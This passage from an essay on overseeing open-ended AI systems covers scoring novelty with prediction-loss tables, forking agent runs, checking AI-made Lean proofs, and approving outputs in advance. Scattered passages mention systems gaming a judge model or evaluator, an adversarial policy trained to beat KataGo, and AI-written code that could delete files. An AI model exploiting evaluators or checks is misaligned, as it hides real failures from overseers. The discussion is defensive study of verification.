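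This unpredictability differs in kind from the surprise in the 2024 definition. Anyone with enough time can calculate step 4,000 of such a system by following the rule, but they have no general way to find the adapted steps.

The theorem also seems unlikely to apply to any program that could actually run. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues give one example, which they acknowledge would have to solve the halting problem. There may be no computable example, at least if the environment is also computable and every adapted step counts. One could run every short program on every state, a little at a time, and list a step whenever a program produced the environment from that step's state. If the system is adapted infinitely often, this search would list infinitely many adapted steps, which no algorithm can do according to the theorem. So the result seems to give the engineer no reason to think that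 her archive can't be checked.

Popper's argument and the argument from skill imply that she can't have tomorrow's program in full today unless she or some machine produces it first. Because of undecidability, she also can't have a perfect test for every possible program. She can still know some property of a program before it arrives if the property follows from something already settled, such as the theorem about comparisons or a language in which every program stops. She should worry most about harms that depend on the new idea itself and that nothing already settled rules out.

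## Testing whether a system is novel and learnable to a given overseer

The engineer has to make predictions and score them to find out how well she will predict her own archive, because she can't work that out from general arguments.

### Filling in a table of losses

The overseer first decides what the artifacts are, who the observer is, and which features the loss covers. Suppose each program is an artifact, she is the observer, and the loss covers only the job each program does.

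The definition compares the overseer's losses at different points in her reading. A human overseer can't unlearn what she has read, so she has to record her predictions as she goes. After reading program 1, she writes down a prediction for each of programs 2 to 5. She then reads program 2, writes new predictions for programs 3 to 5, and so on. She never revises old predictions, so they reflect what she knew when she made them. If the observer is an AI model, an experimenter can save a copy of it at each point and test the copies later.

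For each prediction, she spreads her probability over a list of possible jobs, such as sorting, compressing files and playing a game. The list also needs an entry for "none of these". If she puts 90 percent of her probability there and the next program does something nobody had thought of, she gets a low loss without having predicted what the program would do. So a low loss on that entry shouldn't count as a successful prediction.

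One run of the system gives a single score for each prediction, whereas the definition uses expected losses. She therefore needs several runs and a different reader for each, because someone who has read one archive already knows too much about the next. The readers should have about her level of expertise if the result is to apply to her. Suppose that their average losses, in bits, come out like this (the numbers are imaginary):

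| Programs read | Loss on program 2 | Loss on program 3 | Loss on program 4 | Loss on program 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| 2 | – | 1.1 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 3 | – | – | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| 4 | – | – | – | 3.3 |

The losses rise along every row that has more than one entry, so the archive looks novel as far as the table goes.

The columns test learnability. The readers' loss on program 4 falls from 2.9 to 2.0 to 1.2, as learnability requires. On program 5 it falls from 4.1 to 3.3 and then stays there. Learnability fails at that point because reading programs 3 and 4 didn't help the readers predict program 5.

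The next-program loss, the last entry in each column, shows how abruptly this happened, though someone who checked only the rows would have noticed nothing wrong. The loss rises from 1.0 to 1.2 and then jumps to 3.3. This means the readers gave program 4 about a 44 percent chance just before it arrived, and program 5 about 10 percent.

The table doesn't show why the readers stopped learning. Perhaps program 5 had little to do with programs 3 and 4, or perhaps those programs held clues that the readers couldn't use. The engineer could give the same programs to a more expert colleague. If the colleague's loss on program 5 kept falling, the clues were there and her own readers had missed them. More columns would show whether the readers later recovered.

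A full table for 1,000 programs has 499,500 entries, so in practice she would make predictions at only a few points and only for a random sample of later programs.

When the observer is a program, the table can be much easier to fill in. ROTATE, a training method that generates partners for an agent to cooperate with, keeps every partner. An experimenter who also saved the agent after each round could test every saved version with every later partner. Wang and colleagues instead plotted the agent's regret with each new partner, which is close to the next-artifact loss. In most games, the highest regret in each round declined as training went on. In one layout of the cooking game, it stayed below zero after the eighth round, meaning the agent did better with each new partner than the companion trained specifically for that partner. They attribute this partly to the agent's growing robustness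 and partly to too little training in each round. Training a partner to maximize regret therefore doesn't guarantee high regret.

### What a finite table can establish

No finite record can confirm novelty, and hardly any can refute it. Suppose the table had 1,000 columns and the losses in every row rose all the way to the end. Novelty would still require some later program to be harder than the thousandth, and the table contains no later programs. If the losses instead stopped rising at column 600, program 4,000 might still be harder than anything before it. A finite record can refute novelty only if the loss has a maximum and the readers' expected loss on some program reaches it, since no later program can exceed that maximum.

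Learnability is a claim about every program and every increase in reading, so a single failure refutes it, but no number of successes can confirm it. A refutation is also uncertain, because the readers' average scores only estimate their expected losses. Even if three entries are all 3.3, the expected loss could be declining by too little to detect. A clear rise, which forgetting can cause, would be better evidence against learnability. But for an overseer, it hardly matters whether reading another program reduces her loss by a hundredth of a bit or not at all.

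The overseer can get a usable answer if she limits the question to a stated period, as the finite version of the definition allows, and decides beforehand how large a change would matter to her.

### Judging new things after they arrive

Most researchers measure how new an artifact seems once it exists, instead of asking anyone for predictions. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026), which studies AI agents doing machine learning engineering, describes human annotation as the most reliable signal of novelty but too expensive for more than small samples. Its annotators judged relative change instead of novelty against the whole machine learning literature, so they needed less specialist knowledge.

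Such ratings are related to novelty, but they don't test learnability. They also aren't predictions. A program can be new and still be expected, and a rater who has already seen it may find it hard to say how likely she would have thought it beforehand.

Other researchers use a model to make the judgment. One example is OMNI ("open-endedness via models of human notions of interestingness"), a 2023 system by Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Clune. *TerraLingua* describes it as combining a large pretrained model with search to guide agents toward diverse tasks. A 2024 successor, OMNI-EPIC, applies the idea to training environments written as code.

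Judging a task interesting doesn't fill any entry in the loss table, because a task can be interesting but predictable, or surprising but dull. The judgment also reflects what the model has learned about people in general, who may not share the engineer's interests or gaps in knowledge. *TerraLingua* calls proxy observers like this model "interventionist" and warns that they can obscure what a system would have done without them. A system that pursues high ratings may also learn to exploit the model's quirks, keeping its ratings high while people lose interest.

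*Can LLM Agents Discover?* also uses a model as a judge, but compares the agents' work with human work. A program first finds the human solutions most similar to an agent's solution, and then GPT-5 rates the agent's approach against them from 0 to 4. GPT-5 does the rating because relying on distance alone might lead to a superficial difference being counted as a new algorithm. The score measures what is new to the field, which an expert overseer could already know or a novice could be far from understanding.

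### Distance from everything so far

The 2024 method ASAL, from *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, scores a simulation by how closely its images resemble their nearest earlier matches. The score is

S(θ) = average over T of max ⟨z(T), z(T′)⟩, taking the maximum over all T′ < T

θ stands for the simulation's settings, and z(T) is the list of numbers that CLIP, a model trained on images and text, produces for the image at time T. The angle brackets denote how similar two lists are. A lower score means more novelty, so the search is for the settings with the lowest score.

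The researchers scored all 262,144 simulations in a family that includes Conway's Game of Life for novelty. The Game of Life ranked among the top 5 percent. This is reassuring because people have been finding new things in it for decades, but 5 percent of the family is still about 13,000 simulations. The researchers didn't run this search on simulated flocks or on Lenia, a smoother relative of the Game of Life, because early experiments suggested that novelty was hard to sustain in them.

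The researchers reason that because CLIP's representations are related to human ones, a sequence that is novel to CLIP will also be novel to a person. This is plausible for photographs, but less so for patches of glowing cells. Akhtyrchenko, Katsnelson and Ustyuzhanin (2026) also use an image model in *Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence*, and they warn that artificial life may look unlike anything in the model's training data. The model's measurements may then be noisy or emphasize visual details that don't matter to how the simulation works.

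ASAL would not test learnability even with a perfect model of human vision. A slideshow of unrelated photographs would score very well, although seeing the first hundred would hardly help anyone predict the next.

Later work has kept the basic idea. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) adds a language model that proposes new targets for the simulation to evolve toward. It scores novelty as one minus the highest similarity, so an exact repeat scores zero, and reports that the score rose by 0.009 ± 0.004 from the first simulation to the last. The rise is probably real but very small, and we can't tell from the score alone whether a person would notice it. *Cultural Alien Sampler* (2025) scores both the text of an idea for a painting and the finished image. If novelty declines, its art-making agent can combine more diverse concepts. The paper acknowledges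 that choosing how to represent the art amounts to choosing the observer's perspective.

For automated research, *Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research* (2026) uses a simpler count called P-Novelty:

P = (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_N) / N

Each n is 1 if the idea in that round differs from every earlier idea, and 0 otherwise. In the strict version, an idea is the set of variables the AI changed and their new values. In the coarser version, it is only the set of variables. Suppose an AI tries a learning rate of 0.01, then 0.02, then 0.03, and so on for 100 rounds. Its strict score is 1, the maximum, although anyone could predict the next round. Its coarse score is only 0.01. The coarse score is more sensible here, but it would miss a discovery that depended on an unexpected value of a familiar variable.

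López-Díaz and Gershenson describe syntactic open-endedness as a test of whether a system keeps producing novelty beyond what a fixed, finite description can generate. A long count fails this test because a short rule generates all of it. But a system can keep surprising an overseer while staying within what a fixed description can generate, as AlphaGo did.

### A world of language-model agents

The experiments in *TerraLingua* come closer to testing both conditions. Each run began with 20 language-model agents on a 50-by-50 grid and lasted 3,000 steps unless the population died out first. The agents had to find food and could live for at most 100 steps, but they could reproduce. The artifacts were short texts that agents could leave on the grid for others to read, edit or destroy. The experiments covered eight versions of the world, with five runs of each.

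Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared each new text with all earlier ones and rated its novelty from 0 to 5. The researchers averaged five ratings per text to reduce random variation. In the standard version of the world, where food was scarce, most texts scored zero and only 0.21 percent scored above 4.2. In a version with plentiful food and agents with longer memories, 1.06 percent scored above 4.2, about five times the share in the standard version.

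The researchers also had a model trace which earlier texts each new one drew on. The longest chain of descent averaged 175 links in the standard world, 102 in the abundant one and 51 in a version where agents couldn't see the texts others had left. *TerraLingua* concludes that novelty isn't enough to show open-endedness and that the abundant world's high scores reflected noisier output rather than accumulating culture.

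The conclusion seems right in general, but the comparison between these two worlds supports it less than it appears to. The standard populations survived for 1,671 steps on average and the abundant ones for only 419, so the abundant world had much less time to build long chains. Its texts also had fewer predecessors to differ from, which probably raised their novelty scores. But survival time doesn't explain everything, because populations with scarce food and longer memories lasted 755 steps on average and produced the longest chains, averaging 200 links.

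Chains of descent are the closest thing to evidence of learnability in these experiments. If a text builds on ten earlier ones, someone who has read those ten should be better able to predict it. But nobody tested this, and a chain of near-copies could also grow very long.

A note can be new to a list without being surprising. One note, "Hello, I'm alive!", received the top novelty score of 5 because it appeared at the start of a run, though anyone who has used a chatbot might have guessed that the first note would be a greeting.

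*TerraLingua* includes one actual prediction loss, in its measure of complexity. The researchers ran each text through GPT-2, an old language model, and recorded how low a probability it gave to each successive piece of the text. They gave GPT-2 none of the earlier texts, so the scores fill only the row of the loss table for an observer who has read nothing in the archive. An experimenter could fill in the other rows by giving a model ten earlier texts in one test and a hundred in another.

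The engineer could do the same with her archive and a current model. This would be the easiest way to test both conditions on thousands of programs, but it would measure the model's losses, not hers. A model trained on far more code than she has read may predict programs that baffle her, and its loss may rise because of odd variable names that she would ignore. Before relying on the model's table, she should compare it with her own on a sample of the same programs, checking in particular whether her predictions and the model's stop improving at the same point.

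### Forked runs

Some of the overseer's prediction loss may be unavoidable because what the system makes depends on chance. Ecoffet and colleagues proposed an experiment that could show how much. Researchers would run an open-ended search for a while, copy it, let the copies continue with different random numbers, and measure how far they diverge. The idea comes from research on evolution, where the biologist Stephen Jay Gould asked what would happen if "life's tape" were replayed.

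If the copies diverge, nobody who knows only their shared history can predict all of them well. For a squared-error loss, the best possible expected loss is half the average squared distance between two copies. In the random walk, two walkers who part after step t have an average squared distance of 2(T − t) by step T, and half of that, T − t, matches the observer's expected loss. Any loss the engineer has beyond this minimum comes from her ignorance, so forking lets her separate chance from ignorance over many steps at once.

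An overseer may be unable to predict a system even when every copy of it behaves the same way. Langton's ant involves no chance, so every copy builds the same highway, but the highway still surprises people who know the ant's rules.

Akhtyrchenko and colleagues have since run forks of this kind in Flow-Lenia, a version of Lenia in which patterns compete for a fixed amount of matter. They continued simulations from identical saved states and changed only the random numbers. The copies diverged rapidly until they differed about as much as simulations with different rules. So an overseer couldn't rely on the choice of rules to produce a particular course of events.

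They also found that copies moved further apart when they started from a state whose parts were behaving very differently from one another than when they started from a comparable but more uniform state. This result held in two other kinds of simulation. It suggests that an overseer might be able to tell from a system's present state how uncertain its future is. But they measured the distance between futures with an image model, so their own warning about such models applies here.

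Language-model agents can also diverge very early. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran the same agent repeatedly on the same coding tasks and found that two runs typically differed by the fifth token (a word or part of one). Even with the setting that is supposed to remove randomness, they differed by the 56th. In one case, the first difference was between "Let me search" and "Let me check". It led to different commands, then to different strategies, and only one of the runs succeeded. Many early differences must be harmless, so the engineer should compare copies on the features she cares about rather than their exact words.

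*The Replay Gap* (2026) forked agents partway through their tasks. It rebuilt each agent's surroundings by repeating its earlier commands, and all but one of 11,702 commands gave the same result code as before. Some copies then continued with the same model and others switched to a different one. The study scored how much the later actions differed from the original run, with 0 for identical actions. On the full-difficulty tasks, the average differences were:

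| Original model | Same model, early fork | Same model, late fork | Switched model, early fork | Switched model, late fork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Larger | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.61 |

The larger model repeated itself much more closely than the smaller one, so greater ability doesn't have to mean less predictable actions, though two models are too few to establish a pattern. Late forks also produced smaller differences than early ones. This resembles learnability but doesn't test it, because the late forks covered only the later part of each task. The tasks were ordinary ones with an end, whereas an archive that builds on its own output for months has far more time to drift.

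When the researchers forked the smaller model's runs early, the copies that kept the same model already differed by 0.63. Without those copies, the researchers might have attributed the whole difference of 0.93 to switching models. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) points out that changing one factor after a fork doesn't by itself prove what caused the difference. Experimenters also need repeated runs and a way to rule out other causes.

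With those precautions, the engineer could use forks to study her own influence. She could copy the archive, delete the programs that puzzle her from some copies, leave the others alone, and fill in a loss table for each group. Comparing the tables would show whether her control makes the archive more predictable or merely different.

She would have to plan for this in advance. *AgentGA* (2026), which evolves solutions written by AI agents, doesn't use a fixed random seed for its language model calls or its evolutionary process, so she couldn't recreate a past run from a seed. She would need to save the system's complete state at any point she might want to return to. And if the system has already exchanged messages with people or changed things on the internet, no saved state will include everything that affects what it does next.

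## Checking a finished output that nobody predicted

Once a program is finished, the engineer can examine it instead of guessing about it, so a high prediction loss doesn't make it any harder to check.

Suppose someone asks her which two whole numbers, both greater than 1, multiply to make 8,051. She probably can't answer without a search, but if someone suggests 83 and 97, she can confirm the answer with one multiplication. She doesn't need to have expected those numbers or to know how anyone found them.

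Some famous mathematical questions have answers like this. In 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Fable 5 disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture was that a polynomial map can always be reversed by another polynomial map if a quantity called its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* reports that they found a single counterexample in three dimensions and announced it in a post of 216 characters. A reader can check it by calculating one determinant and showing that the map can't be reversed, for example by finding two inputs that give the same output.

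People can check a result that nobody asked for. During a failed attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, Claude noticed that several published results could be combined. The hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros of a certain function lie on one line, and mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6 percent of them. Anthropic reports that Claude's combination raised the figure to 67.2 percent, and that mathematicians and the proof-checking program Lean then confirmed the result.

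How the engineer can check an output depends on what it is. Software can check a formal proof step by step, and an automatic test can score a faster algorithm or a game-playing program. A new concept or research idea may not have a test yet.

### What a proof checker does

In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Writing one used to be slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, Claude took 11 days to write a formal proof of that theorem.

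A Lean user writes a statement in Lean's language and supplies a proof. The kernel, a small program at Lean's core, checks each step of the proof and accepts it only if a fixed rule allows it, given the axioms and the earlier steps. The check works the same way whether the method is familiar or new to every mathematician. Undecidability doesn't prevent this, because the kernel only has to check the proof it receives, not determine without one whether the statement is true.

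The kernel is still software and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, which Lean accepted because of a bug. According to the developers' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, as excerpted by forum user skybrian, another researcher reduced the disproof three days later to a short proof of a plainly false statement. The developers released a fix within an hour of that report.

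In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a brief spike of such discoveries as AI models became good at finding bugs. The usual defense is to run a proof through several checkers written by different people, since the checkers are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner went further and wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem. He adds that he hasn't yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

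A more common danger is that the proof is valid but the statement doesn't mean what its readers think. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who writes the Xena blog, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Two lines of Lean seem to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive integers a, b and c when n is 3 or more. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the Lean statement is false.

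The engineer would notice that mistake quickly, because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. Suppose she asks for a proof that a program's output is always sorted, but forgets to require that the output contain the same items as the input. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies her statement, and Lean will correctly accept the proof.

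The same gap can appear between a paper and its code. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard found that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code didn't state the main theorem. For one paper on a question open since 1960, the code proved only a corollary. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw a Lean file beside a paper could easily have assumed that it proved the main theorem.

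### Two theorems and 123 libraries

An *operator* turns each vector in a space into another, and a subspace is *invariant* if the operator never moves a vector out of it. The invariant subspace problem was whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional separable complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic released a counterexample that Claude had built. A short calculation can confirm the Jacobian counterexample, but confirming this one takes a proof that none of infinitely many candidate subspaces is invariant. The release included such a proof, in 3,753 lines of Lean.

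In *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), the website Go Check Yourself reported that three separate checkers had accepted the proof. The audit also confirmed that the statement being proved concerned a Hilbert space. This mattered because mathematicians had built similar operators on Banach spaces, a broader class, in the 1980s, so a proof about those would not have been new.

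It then deleted the word "closed" from the statement, and the proof failed, as it should have, because the altered statement is false. Deleting words in this way seems a good habit for an overseer, since it tests whether each one is needed.

Two 2023 preprints, by Per Enflo and Charles Neville, argued that every such operator has an invariant subspace. If the counterexample is right, both must be wrong, so the formal proof settles a disagreement that readers of the preprints had not resolved.

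The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was much larger. Alpöge, who made it with Claude, released it on November 20, 2026, as 17 million lines of Lean. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge released no readable paper. Someone reading a page a minute for eight hours a day would need about 17 months to finish them.

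A day later, volunteers had finished checking the code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they answered four questions that Buzzard had posted the week before:

- **Is the formal statement right?** It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts in Lean and number theory had examined it.
- **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same raw proof file.
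- **Does it prove that statement?** Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
- **Is the proof valid?** Several checkers accepted it, including con-leche and another checker with a formal proof of its own soundness.

The volunteers ran the last of these checks on an inert copy of the proof, so that any malicious code in the original couldn't interfere. Buzzard similarly ran the Fermat proof in a sandbox, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files. An overseer who doesn't know what an artifact contains should take similar precautions before testing it.

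The certificate covers only the statement that the volunteers compared. Alpöge had announced a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns a family of functions, but the communities certified the original hypothesis, which concerns one function. Torres also mentions a 940-page proof of the generalized hypothesis, written by a human and posted the same day. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it. So the 17-million-line proof was easier to certify than the 940-page one, because its author had written it for a machine to check.

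Checking by reading can be slow even for much shorter work. In August 2026 Alpöge announced the solution to a long-standing geometry problem with a paper of nearly 100 pages, written using Claude. Quanta Magazine quotes the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid calling the paper "so poorly written" that he expected trouble with it.

The engineer's archive contains programs rather than theorems, and formal checks of programs have also become easier. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with a company called Theorem that covered 123 open-source libraries. The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of strange inputs to see whether it crashes, and turned each test into a claim about *every* input up to a certain size. Claude proved these claims and, in the process, found bugs that had gone undetected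 for years.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover inputs of less than 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. But the proofs apply only to 239 particular entry points, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They show that the program exits normally, without a crash or memory error, though it could still return the wrong answer.

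### Who checks the specification?

Mathematicians usually agree on what a theorem means before anyone formalizes it, and thousands of them know what the Riemann hypothesis means. An engineer checking a program that nobody expected has no agreed meaning to work from. She has to write a *specification*, a precise statement of what the program should do, and she may get it wrong.

People who write specifications carefully still make many mistakes. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark that tests whether AI can write programs with proofs in Lean. With the help of three AI systems, they found that 80 of its 161 reference specifications were arguably wrong, although the benchmark's creators had accepted each one. The qualifier "arguably" is needed because some task descriptions have more than one defensible reading. In those cases, though, a proof can't show which reading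 the overseer intended.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, specifications and models of the system being verified become the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have a commercial interest in the claim, but the audit of CLEVER supports it.

A long chain of definitions makes the problem worse. Buzzard discusses a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of a branch of algebra. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and he hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked all the important ones. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that the system proved it. This reasoning works for a famous theorem that mathematicians already believe, because a wrong definition would probably have made the statement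 false and the proof impossible. A proof would be much weaker evidence for a program whose intended behavior nobody had settled beforehand.

### Scores and automatic evaluators

A proof checker can quickly and reliably test whether a proof is valid, so a system can make many attempts and discard the failures. The Brief (2026) summarizes a system that proposes proof strategies and uses Lean to verify each step. The system solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a cost of hundreds of dollars per problem. For many other tasks, a system must compare imperfect candidates, so researchers give it an *evaluator*, a program that scores each one.

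Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in 2023, was an early success. One of its problems resembles the card game Set. Each card has eight features, and each feature can take three values. Three cards form a line if, on every feature, they are all alike or all different. The task is to collect as many cards as possible without any three forming a line. A language model wrote short programs that decided which card to add next, and the evaluator counted the cards each program collected. The largest collection had 512 cards, up from the previous record of 496.

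People can verify this result without trusting FunSearch. Any two cards determine the third card that would complete a line, so a checker takes each of the 130,816 pairs in the collection and confirms that its third card isn't in the collection. This check proves that a collection of 512 cards with no lines exists, but not that one of 513 is impossible.

FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve (2025), rewrites longer programs. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the standard method from 1969 needs 49. Anyone can check this by expanding the formulas. Google also used AlphaEvolve to write a rule for assigning jobs to machines. Google says the rule recovers 0.7 percent of its worldwide computing resources. Later in 2025, a group including the mathematician Terence Tao tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best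 known solution in most cases and found a better one in several.

Later systems have made this kind of search more efficient and used it to improve themselves. Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve (2025) found a record-breaking way to pack 26 circles into a square after trying only about 150 programs. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote itself, scored the new versions on a coding benchmark, and raised its success rate from 20 to 50 percent.

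These numbers support different conclusions. The 512 cards and the 48 multiplications are exact facts about finished objects. The 0.7 percent is a measurement of Google's own workload, and a company with a different workload might gain nothing. The 50 percent is a pass rate on a set of tasks, and an agent could improve on those tasks while getting worse at something they don't test. A search that tries many candidates may also exploit a flaw in the evaluator.

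### Superhuman Go programs that lose to simple strategies

A score can be accurate and still miss a serious weakness. KataGo, an open-source Go program built on the same ideas as AlphaZero, plays far better than any human by the usual measures. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it, and that program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

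The program won by leading KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring, rather than by playing Go well. KataGo didn't detect the danger until too late. People could learn the trick, and Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the study, used it to win 14 of 15 games against KataGo without computer help during play.

KataGo's high rating correctly summarized its results against opponents who played more or less normal Go, hardly any of whom had tried this. KataGo had learned largely by playing against itself, so it rarely met an opponent who played so strangely. A rating combines many results into one number, so you can't tell from it which opponents are missing.

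In a 2024 follow-up, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defenses, including further training against the attack. Some stopped the original attack, but none withstood newly trained attackers. These results concern Go programs from several years ago and don't show that every high-scoring system has such a weakness, but they do show that years of excellent results may not reveal one.

This matters for open-endedness because Hughes and colleagues use AlphaGo as a model case. An overseer can easily confirm that such a program won a game. To find out whether it will keep winning against opponents who look for its weaknesses, she has to test it against such opponents.

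### The verifier gap

Both kinds of check require somebody to know what counts as success. *Beyond Fixed Representations* describes two kinds of case where checking is hard. In the first, people know what they want to find out, but the answer is slow or expensive to get. A drug candidate may need years of clinical trials, and a hypothesis in biology may need months of experiments. In the second, no existing test can measure the value of a new idea, because the problems it will help with don't exist yet or because nobody can express them without it. The paper's examples include "entropy", "gene" and "algorithm", whose worth became clear through the theories and technologies people later built on them.

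The paper also gives a condition for when a new concept is worth adding to a language:

L(π) + Σ L_new(f) < Σ L_old(f)

Here π is the concept and L(π) is the length of its definition. L_old(f) is the length of the shortest solution to task f that a search can find within its budget without the concept, and L_new(f) is the corresponding length when the search can use the concept. The sums run over a family of tasks. The concept gives a net reduction in length if it shortens the solutions, in total, by more than the length of its own definition.

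Suppose the archive produces a helper function that takes 40 lines to write and saves five lines in every program that uses it. It reduces the total amount of code only if more than eight programs use it. If three programs can use it today, it adds 25 lines overall, but it may be very useful if next year's programs need it. The overseer knows the formula but can't apply it, because the total includes tasks that nobody has thought of.

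The paper also requires the concept to make some task solvable for the first time. It counts an unsolved task as infinitely long, so the inequality holds automatically if every task is solvable with the concept. The inequality is therefore more informative for tasks that people could already solve.

In the helper function's case, the overseer at least has a measure, the number of lines. *Beyond Fixed Representations* argues that a deep enough idea may change the measure too. This seems right, though the two difficulties may be less distinct than the paper suggests. Someone who waited 50 years could see what "gene" had led to, just as someone who waits ten years can see whether a drug works. The practical difference is that the drug's developers know today what they are waiting for, so they can choose the dose, recruit the patients and say in advance which result would count as failure.

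The paper's remedy is to keep seemingly useless ideas long enough for a use to appear. It suggests a process like human science, where many researchers follow their curiosity in different directions and the community later discovers which concepts were fruitful. This may work well for finding value, but it is a much worse way to handle harmful ideas, because they would be kept until their harm became clear.

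### Can anyone judge a proposal before the research is done?

When no test exists, an overseer can ask experts which ideas look promising. She might also ask an AI model, especially if the archive produces more ideas than experts can read. Before relying on the model, she could check its judgment by showing it pairs of research proposals and counting how often it picks the one that experts prefer.

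Suppose the model agrees with the experts on 60 of 100 pairs. Coin flips would match the experts on about 50, and on 60 or more roughly one time in 35. If she tried several models and kept the best, a score that high would be even more likely to occur by chance. A score of 60 would be only weak evidence that the model can judge proposals at all.

A model that proves hard theorems may still be a poor judge of which research to do next. *Beyond Fixed Representations* observes that AI discovery has advanced fastest where checking is easy and automatic, as it is for proofs and code. No such check exists for the merit of a research proposal, so models can't be trained against one.

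Her test would also measure only agreement with experts, who may be wrong or disagree with one another. She wouldn't know which proposal in each pair led to better research unless somebody carried out both. A model with excellent but unusual judgment would get a low score. This is a serious limitation for an open-ended system, because the ideas that most need judging are the ones that depart from what experts already think.

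### Three programs in one morning

Suppose three programs arrive in the archive. The first sorts lists and comes with a proof in Lean. The second assigns jobs to machines and has the best score so far. The third defines an odd new data structure that nobody has a use for.

With the sorting program, the engineer mainly has to decide how much time to spend on the statement. She can leave the proof to several checkers, but she or a colleague should read every definition that the statement depends on and also try the program on a few lists. If the statement is wrong, the proof will still look correct. The error will probably show up when someone uses the program for a purpose that the statement didn't cover, and the certificate may make people slower to suspect it.

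The job scheduler's score measures how it did on the jobs in the test. She has to decide how much the jobs she uses it for can differ from those, and whether to pay someone to look for cases where it does badly. Otherwise, the first sign of trouble may be a sudden failure after a long run of good results. Keeping some tests hidden from the system would help, because a program that does much better on the visible tests than on the hidden ones has probably adapted to the visible ones.

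She can't test the data structure's value at all, so she has to choose between letting later programs build on it, setting it aside and throwing it out. If she lets programs build on it, she may not discover any harm it causes until many of them depend on it. She will probably never know if she throws out something valuable, because the programs that would have used it won't exist. Storage is cheap, so she could set aside most of what she can't judge. Each year, she could also add a random sample of it to an isolated copy of the archive and see whether newer programs use it.

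## Approving outputs before they exist

The engineer can check programs after they arrive only if nothing depends on them in the meantime. If the system installs each new program on customers' machines overnight, she has to give permission before the programs exist. Since she can't read them yet, she might instead approve a range of outcomes, such as any program that uses less than a gigabyte of memory, or a process, such as releasing whatever passes a certain set of tests. Or she might approve a limited number of steps and then look again.

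### Surprise within known bounds

Robot designers faced this problem long before anyone used language models for open-ended search. In *Surprise versus unsurprise*, Ronald and Sipper (2001) asked what the emergence test they had helped devise meant for companies that sell robots. They distinguished "unsurprise", which is no surprise at all, from "unsurprising surprise", which stays within well-defined bounds, and "surprising surprise", which leaves the observer completely taken aback.

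Two invented robots illustrate the two lower grades. The first is a mail cart that follows lines painted on an office floor. Its designer understands the geometry and knows how such carts behave, so he can lay out a route and expect no surprises. The second robot picks up litter at night. Its designer bred its behavior by an evolutionary method instead of programming it, and tests show that it collects 72 percent of the items on the floor. He can't fully explain how, and if the company wanted the robot to work somewhere else, he would have to evolve it again. The company's president is happy with 72 percent and ready to pay for the robot.

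The president has approved a range of outcomes without knowing what the robot will do on any given night. That seems reasonable for litter. But if the tests used only 100 items, the true collection rate could easily be anywhere between 63 and 81 percent. The 72 percent figure also covers only what the testers counted, so the robot might be collecting other things too, such as somebody's handwritten notes.

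Ronald and Sipper think that only extremely rigorous testing can justify confidence in such a product. Classical engineering relies on theories whose limits engineers know, but an evolved robot has no such theory behind it. They propose that any technology passing the emergence test should trigger "a stringent review of the testing process" before a company signs off the design. One of their examples is a method for sharing work among web servers that performs well until traffic reaches capacity and then fails abruptly.

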